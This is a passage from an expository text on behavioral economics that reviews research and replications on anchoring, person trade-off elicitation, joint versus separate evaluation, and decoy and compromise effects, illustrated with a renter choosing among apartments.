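In the first selling experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, people with the highest numbers asked for more than those with the lowest for all six goods. This would be unlikely if anchors did nothing, so they did not conclude that the effect is zero. But the effect was small, and it disappeared for lotteries. The change of anchor may explain part of the difference. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants said they found their social security number informative.

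The stable keyboard prices are weaker evidence of stored preferences than they look. A student who knows what keyboards cost in shops can name a steady price without a steady view of what a keyboard is worth to her. The sounds are a better test because nobody has seen a price for them.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents, compared with 50% more in the original. The standardized difference, which is the gap between the groups divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.26, compared with about 0.94 in the original. The Bologna estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.71, so the result was compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. Both studies cut off all prices above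 $1 for the analysis, and the Bologna difference vanished without this step. A closer comparison is impossible because the data from the original experiment no longer exist.

Maniadis and colleagues use the case to argue for caution about surprising findings in general. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly find an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses, they will report 8 real effects and 4 or 5 false ones. If they reported only effects that also appeared in a second, independent experiment, they would report about 6 real effects and almost no false ones.

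Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices there were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall. The anchor's effect was about as large as in the original, relative to the effect of making the sound longer. The three also noted that the original paper contained five experiments on prices with strong statistical results, which selective reporting would be unlikely to produce. These results answer the worry that the effect isn't real, but they don't establish its size.

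The best evidence on whether arbitrary numbers affect the prices people name is a pooled estimate. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies in which people named a buying or selling price after seeing a number.

| Studies | Number of studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Number explicitly random | 23 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
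| Number given without explanation | 20 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Number relevant to the item | 10 | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| Real consequences for every participant | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a standardized difference of roughly 0.4, less than half the size of the effect in the original sound experiment. Results varied widely between studies. The lower figure for real consequences may be due to other features of those eight studies, since incentives made no discernible difference once Li and colleagues took such features into account. Maniadis co-wrote this analysis and both replications, so the three are not fully independent. However, a much larger synthesis by other researchers, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 2,601 effects on judgments of all kinds, including factual guesses. The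 average standardized difference was large, at 0.83, but they found evidence of reduced or no effects when the anchors were random numbers or when people had incentives.

The claim that two random digits can triple what people will pay for ordinary goods has not held up. Irrelevant numbers do shift the prices people name somewhat, which would not happen if everyone were reporting an exact stored value. This fits the view that people start with a range of values better than the view that they start with an exact rate or with nothing at all. The range is probably narrow for familiar goods and wider for things people have never priced. The point about orderly demand also still holds, because it depends on logic and not on the size of the effect. Whether a first answer determines later ones for long is the least certain, because the evidence comes from short sessions and the most direct test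 had 44 participants.

### How many patients equal one of another kind

Health agencies sometimes need to know whether the public would give some patients priority over others. One way to find out is the *person trade-off*, in which people say how many patients of one kind they would treat in place of a given number of another kind. This gives a trade-off rate between people without using money. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade Off*, describe how they planned to use it in Australia to compare children with adults.

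A respondent first chooses between treating 100 children and 100 adults who would gain the same amount of health. If she chooses the children, the next questions reduce the number of children until she no longer prefers them. If she stops preferring them at 50, she gives a child's health gain twice the weight of an adult's.

Peasgood and colleagues list starting-point bias as a known risk of the method. It would arise if respondents found a range of rates acceptable. Suppose a respondent thinks that anything from 40 to 80 children could reasonably equal 100 adults. If the questions start at 100 children and work down, she stops preferring the children at 80, which gives a child a weight of 1.25. If they start at 10 children and work up, she stops preferring the adults at 40, which gives a weight of 2.5. Both answers fit her view, but the weight on treating a child is twice as high in the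 second survey.

Researchers commonly deal with this by randomly giving respondents different starting points. This lets them measure how much the starting point affects answers, although it still influences each individual answer. Peasgood and colleagues instead started everyone at 100 against 100, accepting that this biases answers toward equal treatment. They argue that equality is a reasonable anchor because it is already the default in health policy. That is a reason to accept this particular bias, but it would not help in a comparison without a default, such as blindness against chronic pain.

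Starting points are a recognized risk, but that doesn't establish that they affect the weights. In one reassuring test, Petrou and colleagues found in 2013 that using 1,000 patients instead of 100 had minimal impact on the weights. However, that test concerned the size of the groups, while the worry about starting points is mainly about the ratio between them.

Some respondents have no trade-off rate, because they would treat their preferred group however small it became. After the usual four to six questions, researchers can't tell such a person from someone with a very strong preference who would eventually switch. In some studies, they then supply the rate themselves by assigning a value between zero and the last number the person saw, so that they can include everyone in the average.

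## Options judged alone and options judged side by side

People can judge a price against an arbitrary number or against another option. To study the effect of other options, researchers keep the question and the answer scale the same and change only how many options each person sees. In *joint evaluation*, people judge the options side by side. In *separate evaluation*, each person judges one option without seeing the others. Ines evaluates apartments jointly when she reads the agent's list of five. If she turns them all down and the agent then calls whenever a new one comes up, she is much closer to separate evaluation.

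### Two used dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a used music dictionary. One group read that the store had two dictionaries, both published in 1993, and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups read that the store had only one dictionary and said how much they would pay for it.

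| Entries | Condition | Average price, seen together | Average price, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Like new | $19 | $24 |
| 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $27 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, offers were $4 higher for the smaller. The $4 difference alone could be due to chance, but the change between the two conditions was too large to be explained that way.

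Compatibility can't explain the reversal, because everyone answered in dollars. Hsee attributes it to *evaluability*, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given value is good or bad. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore has to judge it mostly by its cover. A student who sees both learns that one has twice as many entries, and the cover matters less.

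We can express this as a weighted sum in which the price is *k* + *aE* + *bC*, where *E* is 1 for 20,000 entries and 0 for 10,000, and *C* is 1 for an intact cover and 0 for a torn one. The constant *k* is the price of a torn dictionary with 10,000 entries. Hsee didn't offer one, but if we assume that students would pay $15 for it in either condition, the average prices determine both weights, *a* and *b*.

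| Mode | *a* (10,000 more entries) | *b* (intact cover) | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | $12 | $4 | 15 + 4 = $19 | 15 + 12 = $27 |
| Separate | $5 | $9 | 15 + 9 = $24 | 15 + 5 = $20 |

If each extra entry adds the same amount, an intact cover is worth about 3,300 entries to students who compare and 18,000 to students who don't. A different *k* would change these trade-off rates, but *a* would still be $8 higher than *b* in joint evaluation and $4 lower in separate evaluation.

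### A standard supplied in words

If the second dictionary matters because it shows how many entries are normal, telling people the normal number should have the same effect. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students read that lower distortion means better sound, and some also read that most players on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

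| Information about distortion | Mode | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Separate | $222 | $177 |

When students were shown the range, the judgments of those who each saw only one player put the two players in the same order as the judgments of those who saw both. Showing the range doesn't make sound more important relative to capacity, so prominence can't explain why the reversal disappeared.

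The result also affects what the dictionary experiment can show about stored preferences. A person with a fixed trade-off rate should ignore a change of menu only if it brings no new information, and in this experiment the change did bring new information. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Rational Choice in Context* that seemingly incidental features of a choice can carry information, so different answers in different contexts need not be errors. For example, a student could have a settled view of how much good sound is worth without knowing whether 0.01% counts as good sound.

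A buyer can learn from the range that 0.01% is near the bottom of the market, but not whether she could hear the distortion. Hsee and colleagues also note that the same difference affects judgments more when the range is narrow. An extra 20 points on a business school admission test looks more impressive if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

In another experiment, 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score on an invented exam. Each student saw only one score.

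| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The range is 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who had no standard barely distinguished the worst score from the best. Those who knew the average mostly sorted scores into good and bad, and only those who knew the range gave each score a clearly different rating.

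Evaluation mode may also contribute to the reversals with gambles, since people usually choose between bets in pairs and price them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* found that people preferred riskier bets when they saw bets separately and safer ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or pricing. But evaluation mode can't be the whole explanation, since reversals with delayed payments were rare when people rated the payments one at a time.

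### Twenty-four dishes or forty

The larger dictionary was better in one way and worse in another, but in Hsee (1998), *Less Is Better*, one option contained everything in the other and more. In that study, 104 students imagined a clearance sale at a store where dinnerware usually cost $30 to $60 a set. The small set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all intact. The large set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces.

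| Set | Intact pieces | Average price, seen together | Average price, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pieces | 31 | $32.03 | $23.25 |
| 24 pieces | 24 | $29.70 | $32.69 |

Students who saw only one of the two sets offered over $9 more for the smaller one. Presumably they couldn't tell whether 31 intact pieces was a lot, but they knew that a set with nine broken pieces was incomplete. Hsee points out that none of them knowingly preferred fewer dishes, because only the experimenter could see that the larger set included the smaller one. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example with baseball cards, where people who judge one set alone tend to put a higher value on ten valuable cards than on ten valuable cards plus three cheaper ones.

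Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a cup that was too large. In a third experiment, every student judged only one gift, and they rated a friend who gave them a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The scarf was near the top of the store's price range for scarves, and the coat was near the bottom of the range for coats.

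Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these three experiments with 403 participants. The table shows standardized differences. Positive values mean that people favored the smaller option when they judged each option alone, or the larger option when they judged both side by side.

| Experiment | Alone, original | Alone, replication | Side by side, original | Side by side, replication |
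|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | | |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinner sets | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The less-is-better effect replicated in all three. The preference for the larger dinner set in joint evaluation did not, as its 95% confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.23) included zero. In the 2025 SIPS conference talk *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, the replication team described the less-is-better effect as surprising and the joint-evaluation preference as obvious, yet the joint-evaluation preference was weaker. Perhaps this is because people dislike owning or throwing out broken dishes. If so, some of the low price for the large set reflects a real preference and not only a failure to judge the number of pieces.

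### Mode, knowledge and nature

Hsee and Jiao Zhang later combined these results in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), which covers when people are sensitive to the value of an attribute they care about. On their account, sensitivity depends on whether people see options alone or together, what they know about the attribute, and the nature of the attribute itself. Seeing a second option helps because it provides a standard. Knowledge helps too, so someone who sells dinnerware can judge a 31-piece set without seeing another. The nature of the attribute matters because people have an inborn sense of whether a room is too cold, but none of whether a diamond is large. Any one of these factors can be enough, so people should be least sensitive when they see one option, know little about the usual values and have no inborn scale.

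The theory also predicts when people will misjudge how much a difference matters. Someone comparing two diamonds can easily see which is larger but may forget that the owner will usually see only one of them.

Hsee and Zhang (2004) tested this kind of mistake earlier, in *Distinction Bias*. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others made this prediction for only one figure.

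| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures seen | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who considered only one sales figure cared a lot about whether anyone had bought the book but little about how many people had. Students who compared the figures expected the difference between 80 and 240 copies to matter enormously. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade from A to D, the two groups gave almost the same answers, presumably because students know what each grade means.

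### Which judgment to trust

The main argument for joint evaluation is that people know more when they compare options. Hsee and colleagues cite a survey that asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds each year. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. If these answers reflect preferences, saving another 198,000 birds is worth $8. More plausibly, respondents had no idea whether 2,000 was a large number of bird deaths. In a study of other goods, people who each evaluated several amounts were much more sensitive to quantity.

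People may give an attribute little weight because they find it hard to judge, even if they care about it very much. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) makes this point about the subjective value of life-changing experiences.

The argument against joint evaluation is that people usually live with one option at a time. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between two equally priced pairs of loudspeakers. One pair sounds slightly better but is ugly. She can hear the difference in the store, so she buys the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, but she sees the speakers every day.

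Hsee and Zhang tested whether people comparing two options pick the one that would make them happier. The study involved 243 students in China. One group chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. A second group was told to choose whichever option would make other students happiest, and 65% of them also picked the failure. Two more groups were each given one option without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, the success group rated their overall experience 2.4 and the failure group −0.7. The larger chocolate made people no happier than the smaller one.

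Overestimating the chocolate doesn't fully explain these choices, though. Students choosing for themselves predicted, on average, that the topic would change their happiness by 3.1 points and the chocolate by 1.3, so their own predictions favored the success story. Some may have taken the bigger reward without considering which option would make them happier.

The evidence from replications is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online participants. It reproduced the results for the poetry book. The other experiment compared people's predictions about working through lists of pleasant or unpleasant words with how they felt afterwards. In the original, people who compared the lists overestimated how much the number of words would matter, but the replication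 did not consistently find this. The better-supported result is therefore about imagined happiness. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the chocolate experiment has yet to be repeated.

Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, argues on philosophical grounds against relying on comparison. Suppose a snobbish buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems to qualify next to a very cheap Kia, but not on its own. If he buys the Jaguar and stops thinking about the Kia, he loses the contrast that made the Jaguar appealing. Jian accepts that comparison can reveal real merits and that separate judgments can be mistaken. The objection applies when one option distorts how a person sees the other's features. Students who saw the second dictionary, by contrast, learned something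 true about the first, which would still be true after the second was sold.

Which mode to trust therefore depends partly on what the choice is for. Hsee and colleagues limit their warning about joint evaluation mainly to choices meant to produce a good experience, such as buying loudspeakers. The warning matters little for the birds, because the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 deaths is important even if a donor can't feel it. Ines's apartment is a harder case. Five more minutes on the train and €50 more in rent may each look important on the agent's list and go unnoticed once she has moved in. Her trade-off rate could therefore give too much weight to either one as a guide to where she would be happier.

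Some reversals are hard to resolve even with a clear purpose. In a 1992 experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they judged the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues think that $600 is hard to judge alone, while unequal treatment is easy to recognize. Bazerman and colleagues later suggested that people follow what they want when they see one settlement and what they think they should want when they compare two. On that account, extra information doesn't show which answer is right, because a person could reasonably stand by either.

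Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either joint or separate evaluation is reliable. In one example, voters who compared two candidates for Congress side by side favored one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction over one who would create 1,000 and had a clean record. When the candidates were judged separately, the one with the clean record did better. A campaign that knows this can choose whichever form of evaluation helps its candidate. In 1996, Hsee likewise advised sellers and job applicants to seek a direct comparison with their rival if they are better on an attribute that is hard to judge, and to avoid one if they are better on an attribute that is easy to judge. Developers who collect ratings of AI answers also choose whether raters see the answers singly or in pairs.

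## How an added option changes a choice between two others

People's preference between two options can change when a third is added, even if hardly anyone wants the third. Suppose Ines has narrowed the agent's list to the canal apartment (€1,000, 35 minutes) and the suburban one (€850, 60 minutes). If a minute is worth more than €6 to her, she should prefer the canal apartment, whatever else is on the list.

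Now the agent puts the highway apartment (€1,100, 40 minutes) back on the list. It is more expensive than the canal apartment and farther away, but closer than the suburban one. An option that is clearly worse than one of the others, but not worse than all of them, is a *decoy*. The option that is better than the decoy is the *target* (here, the canal apartment), and the remaining one is the *competitor*. Psychologists call it the *attraction effect* when the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

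The agent could instead add the downtown apartment (€1,300, 15 minutes), which is no worse overall than either of the others. The canal apartment is then in the middle on both rent and distance. If people now favor it more strongly over the suburban one, that is a *compromise effect*.

### Two principles and three beers

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, introduced the attraction effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated it and predicted the compromise effect. In Simonson's study, 372 business students chose between beers described by six-pack price and a quality rating. Some saw two beers, and others saw the same two plus a decoy.

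| Menu | $1.90, quality 65 | $2.80, quality 75 | Added beer | Expensive beer's share ÷ cheap beer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beers | 31% | 69% | | 2.2 |
| Plus a beer at $2.20, quality 65 | 43% | 55% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Plus a beer at $3.10, quality 75 | 19% | 77% | 4% | 4.1 |

These shares violate two principles of standard choice theory. *Regularity* requires that adding an option never raises the share of an option already on the menu. If P(*x*; *A*) is the share of people who choose *x* from menu *A*, and menu *B* contains everything in *A* and more, then P(*x*; *A*) ≥ P(*x*; *B*). But the cheap beer's share rose from 31% to 43% when its decoy was added, and the expensive beer's rose from 69% to 77%.

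*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same whatever else is on the menu, so P(*x*; *A*) / P(*y*; *A*) = P(*x*; *B*) / P(*y*; *B*) for any menus *A* and *B* that include both options. Here the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.3 with one decoy and rose to 4.1 with the other. Any violation of regularity also violates independence. When there are only two beers, their shares add up to 100%, so if adding a third raises one beer's share, the other's must fall, which changes the ratio.

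Independence can fail without regularity failing, and this matters for whether people have settled preferences. Suppose 50 of 100 renters prefer the canal apartment and 50 prefer the suburban one. A second, nearly identical canal apartment is then listed, and the people who like the canal split evenly between the two. The shares are now 25, 25 and 50. The original canal apartment used to have the same share as the suburban one and now has half as much, so independence fails even though nobody has changed their mind. Regularity can't fail while everyone's ranking stays fixed, because a person with a fixed ranking never switches to an old option when a new one is added. If Simonson's groups were alike, at least 12 students in 100 would choose the expensive beer from the pair but the cheap one when the menu also included the cheap beer's decoy.

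Testing the compromise effect is more complicated, because a new option also takes customers from its neighbors. Simonson avoided this problem in some menus by including a third option marked as unavailable. When students chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition rating of 90 and one 6 miles away with a rating of 75, half picked the closer one. When the list also showed an unavailable apartment 1 mile away with a rating of 60, 66% picked the one 6 miles away. Students could choose from the same two apartments in both cases, so by either principle the shares should have stayed the same. Across five product categories, an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was in the middle.

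### How a decoy might work

Huber and colleagues gave 153 students choices in six categories, including cars, restaurants and lotteries. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average increase across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. The effect was smaller when each student's own choices were compared. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In 69 of 552 cases, a student switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 cases a student switched the other way. Most of the switching therefore looks like ordinary inconsistency, and the decoy accounts for a net shift of about 5% of choices. Huber and colleagues thought that some students had repeated their earlier answers.

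A decoy may help the target by widening the range of quality among the options. In one example, the target cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Adding a decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 widens the range from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should help the target even more. But in the experiment, moderate and extreme decoys of this kind both raised the target's share by 13 points, so the wider range can't be the whole explanation.

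Simonson suggested that the decoy gives people a reason to choose the target. People who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can still point out that the target is better than the decoy. This reason should be most useful to someone who has to defend the choice to people whose tastes they don't know. Simonson told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their decisions, and promised the others confidentiality. On average, being the target rather than the competitor raised a product's share by 17 percentage points more among students who expected to be evaluated. Expecting evaluation did not reliably strengthen the compromise effect.

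Simonson also had 21 graduate students think aloud. One, who had rated distance 10 out of 10 in importance for a supermarket and variety 4, at first picked the closest store, but switched after noticing that another store was both closer and better stocked than a third. In 41 of 82 decisions, students chose the target without first saying that one attribute was more important. Only 39% of those choices agreed with the importance ratings they had given earlier, compared with more than 80% of the other choices. Part of that gap comes from how Simonson sorted the decisions, since a student who starts with the more important attribute will usually follow it. Still, the supermarket shopper dropped a stated priority because of a comparison with a store that could have been ignored.

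### Numbers, photographs and wine

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect had described each option with two numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the effect also occurs when people can taste, see or recognize what they are choosing. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. If the attraction effect held, adding a half-strength grape drink would have made the regular grape more popular, but its share fell from 53% to 39%, just short of a statistically significant drop. Frederick and colleagues call such a drop a *repulsion effect*.

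They then changed only how they presented one attribute of the options. In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy offering a 23% chance of $507. Some saw the chances as percentages and others as the shaded part of a wheel. In another experiment, people chose between televisions whose picture quality appeared as a rating or as a photograph.

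| Choice | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, large prizes | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, small prizes | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Quality rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

A larger online survey of 4,033 people again found an attraction effect when televisions were presented with ratings, but not when they were presented with photographs. The repulsion effect did not recur. Across the project, Frederick and colleagues found significant attraction effects in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or verbal description to the numbers. They found none in 27 tests where people could see or experience at least one attribute.

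The table also shows that, even without a decoy, the riskier gamble was 10 to 13 points more popular when people saw a wheel instead of a percentage. This presentation effect is about the same size as the attraction effect, so even a choice between the two gambles alone doesn't give a neutral measure of how people trade off chances against prizes.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product and obtained 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than they expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

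Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), they argued that the effect shouldn't appear when people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ widely in how they weight the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. This is a reasonable objection to Frederick and colleagues' test with moldy oranges, but a weaker objection to their test with the wheels. People almost never chose the decoy gamble in either format, and their estimates of the chances from the pictures were accurate on average, so they could probably see that it was worse.

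Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) criticize the literature for studying only people who are close to indifferent between the options. If the effect occurs only when people are nearly indifferent, that would fit the idea that people hold a range of acceptable trade-off rates. It would also mean that the large effects in classic experiments are a poor guide to choices where most people have a clear favorite.

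Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tested the reply with movies. They met all the conditions Huber and colleagues had listed, found an attraction effect of precisely zero, and concluded that the effect may be limited to stylized experimental materials.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* proposes that the effect also requires people to see the decoy as worse than the target but not as worse than the competitor. The options' listed attributes don't guarantee this. For example, one rectangle might be 10 units wide and 5 high, another 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, only the first rectangle is clearly better than the decoy. But someone asked to find the largest shape compares areas of 50, 50 and 40, and the decoy is smaller than both. In the experiments,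 such rectangles arranged in a triangle produced no attraction effect overall. Star-like shapes, designed so that the decoy looked clearly smaller only next to the target, did produce one.

The same reasoning applies to apartments. If Ines values a minute at €10, the highway apartment scores 1,500, which is worse than both the canal apartment (1,350) and the suburban one (1,450), so being better than the highway apartment doesn't set either one apart. For someone who hasn't yet combined rent and minutes into a single score, only the canal apartment is clearly better than the highway one. On this account, the decoy works on people who choose without a trade-off rate.

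A visual format doesn't always remove the effect. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which the options appeared as points on a scatterplot. Two produced good evidence of an attraction effect, and the third was inconclusive. People can read and compare amounts on a scatterplot much as they can in a table, which they can't do with a photograph of a room.

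The largest test outside the laboratory used 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had better customer ratings. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on offer, its share of the pair's sales rose by roughly 1%. The shift was much weaker or absent among people who bought wine often.

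Devine and colleagues didn't know what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what other customers bought in the same store on the same day. They didn't assign wines to stores at random, and a store whose customers like cheap wine may stock a different selection, which could produce some of the shift without any decoy effect. Because they analyzed only purchases of the two target wines, the result concerns the ratio between the two and can't show that either one's total share rose. Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

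### Menus as information

The principles assume that a new option tells people nothing about the old ones. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that this assumption often fails. They accept that people must construct preferences at least some of the time, and say the important question is whether people do so reasonably. Participants in experiments often face unfamiliar or even fictitious products, so they look to the context for clues. If the clues reasonably change participants' beliefs, and their preferences change to match, McKenzie and colleagues call the result "dynamically coherent", even though it violates principles that assume fixed beliefs.

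Ines has just moved to the city and may not know what a shorter trip normally costs there. The highway apartment costs €250 more than the suburban one and saves 20 minutes, or €12.50 per minute. If other tenants pay that much, the trains may be worse than she imagined. The canal apartment costs only €6 per minute saved, which looks like a bargain now that she can compare it with the highway listing. She could change her mind for this reason without any change in how much she dislikes crowded trains.

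A similar argument can justify choosing the middle option. If sellers stock what customers want, the middle of the selection is probably close to what a typical customer likes. Someone who knows little about calculators but has ordinary needs could sensibly start with the middle option.

This view explains several of the findings. A renter can't take an unavailable apartment but can still learn about the market from it, so it makes sense that seeing one can change the choice between the other two. People who buy wine every week have little to learn from the wines on offer, and they showed little or no effect. The view also fits the evaluability experiment with CD players.

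Simonson's beer study is harder to reconcile with the view that preferences exist beforehand, because the questionnaire stated the range of prices and quality ratings on the market. The students didn't need a decoy to learn whether 65 was a low rating, yet the decoys still changed their choices. A defender of that view could reply that the ranges don't show how much a given quality costs, while a $3.10 beer rated 75 shows that $2.80 is a good price for that rating.

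That reply doesn't work for gambles. A person who knows that one bet gives a 73% chance of $197 and another a 28% chance of $516 has nothing more to learn about either from a third bet. Yet the decoy doubled the riskier bet's share in the experiment by Frederick and colleagues. Simonson cites two other studies in which people played one of their chosen gambles for real money, and both found the effect. The reply also doesn't explain why the effect vanished with the wheels, which conveyed nearly the same information as the percentages. Nor does a decoy give any information about the size of a star on a screen. In these cases it seems to change how people compare the options, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply apply an exact trade-off rate they already have.

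The pressure to justify a choice fits the information view only partly. A student who has to justify a choice to classmates has good reason to pick a beer that is easy to defend, but that is a different goal from picking the better beer. The diluted Kool-Aid result doesn't fit the view well, since people had tasted both drinks, and tasting a weak grape drink gives no information about how the regular one tastes.

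McKenzie and colleagues would therefore rather help people reason well about a decision than exploit their apparent biases to steer them toward a particular outcome, as designers usually do. For menus, this would mean offering a selection from which people can draw correct conclusions. Ines learns something about local rents if the agent lists the highway apartment because it happens to be vacant. If the agent, or software that selects listings, includes it to make the canal apartment look cheap, the same inference misleads her. Customers may suspect such a motive, and Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social inferences from choice context* that dominated options can make people distrust whoever put them on the menu.

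## What stays the same when people are asked again

The highway apartment can make the canal apartment look good only because Ines already wants low rent and a short trip. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift point out in *The Synthesis of Preference* that the attraction effect always depends on such preferences, since a person who didn't care about price or quality couldn't tell which option was the decoy. Similarly, nearly all the MBA students who priced wine after writing down their digits gave the better bottle a higher price than the ordinary one.

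People therefore know beforehand whether they want more or less of something, but that alone doesn't tell them how much of one thing they would give up for another. Some researchers argue that people have this trade-off rate too, but need practice to find it.

### Discovering a preference through practice

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, set out this view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His *discovered preference hypothesis* holds that each person has coherent preferences, which their decisions don't necessarily reveal. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott thought biases can influence people in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable preferences. On this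 view, Ines's first answers about rent might not match her preferences, but after several years of renting she would give €10 a minute whichever way she was asked. Braga and Starmer (2005) describe a similar reading in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, in which the anomalies are errors in what people state and don't contradict standard theory.

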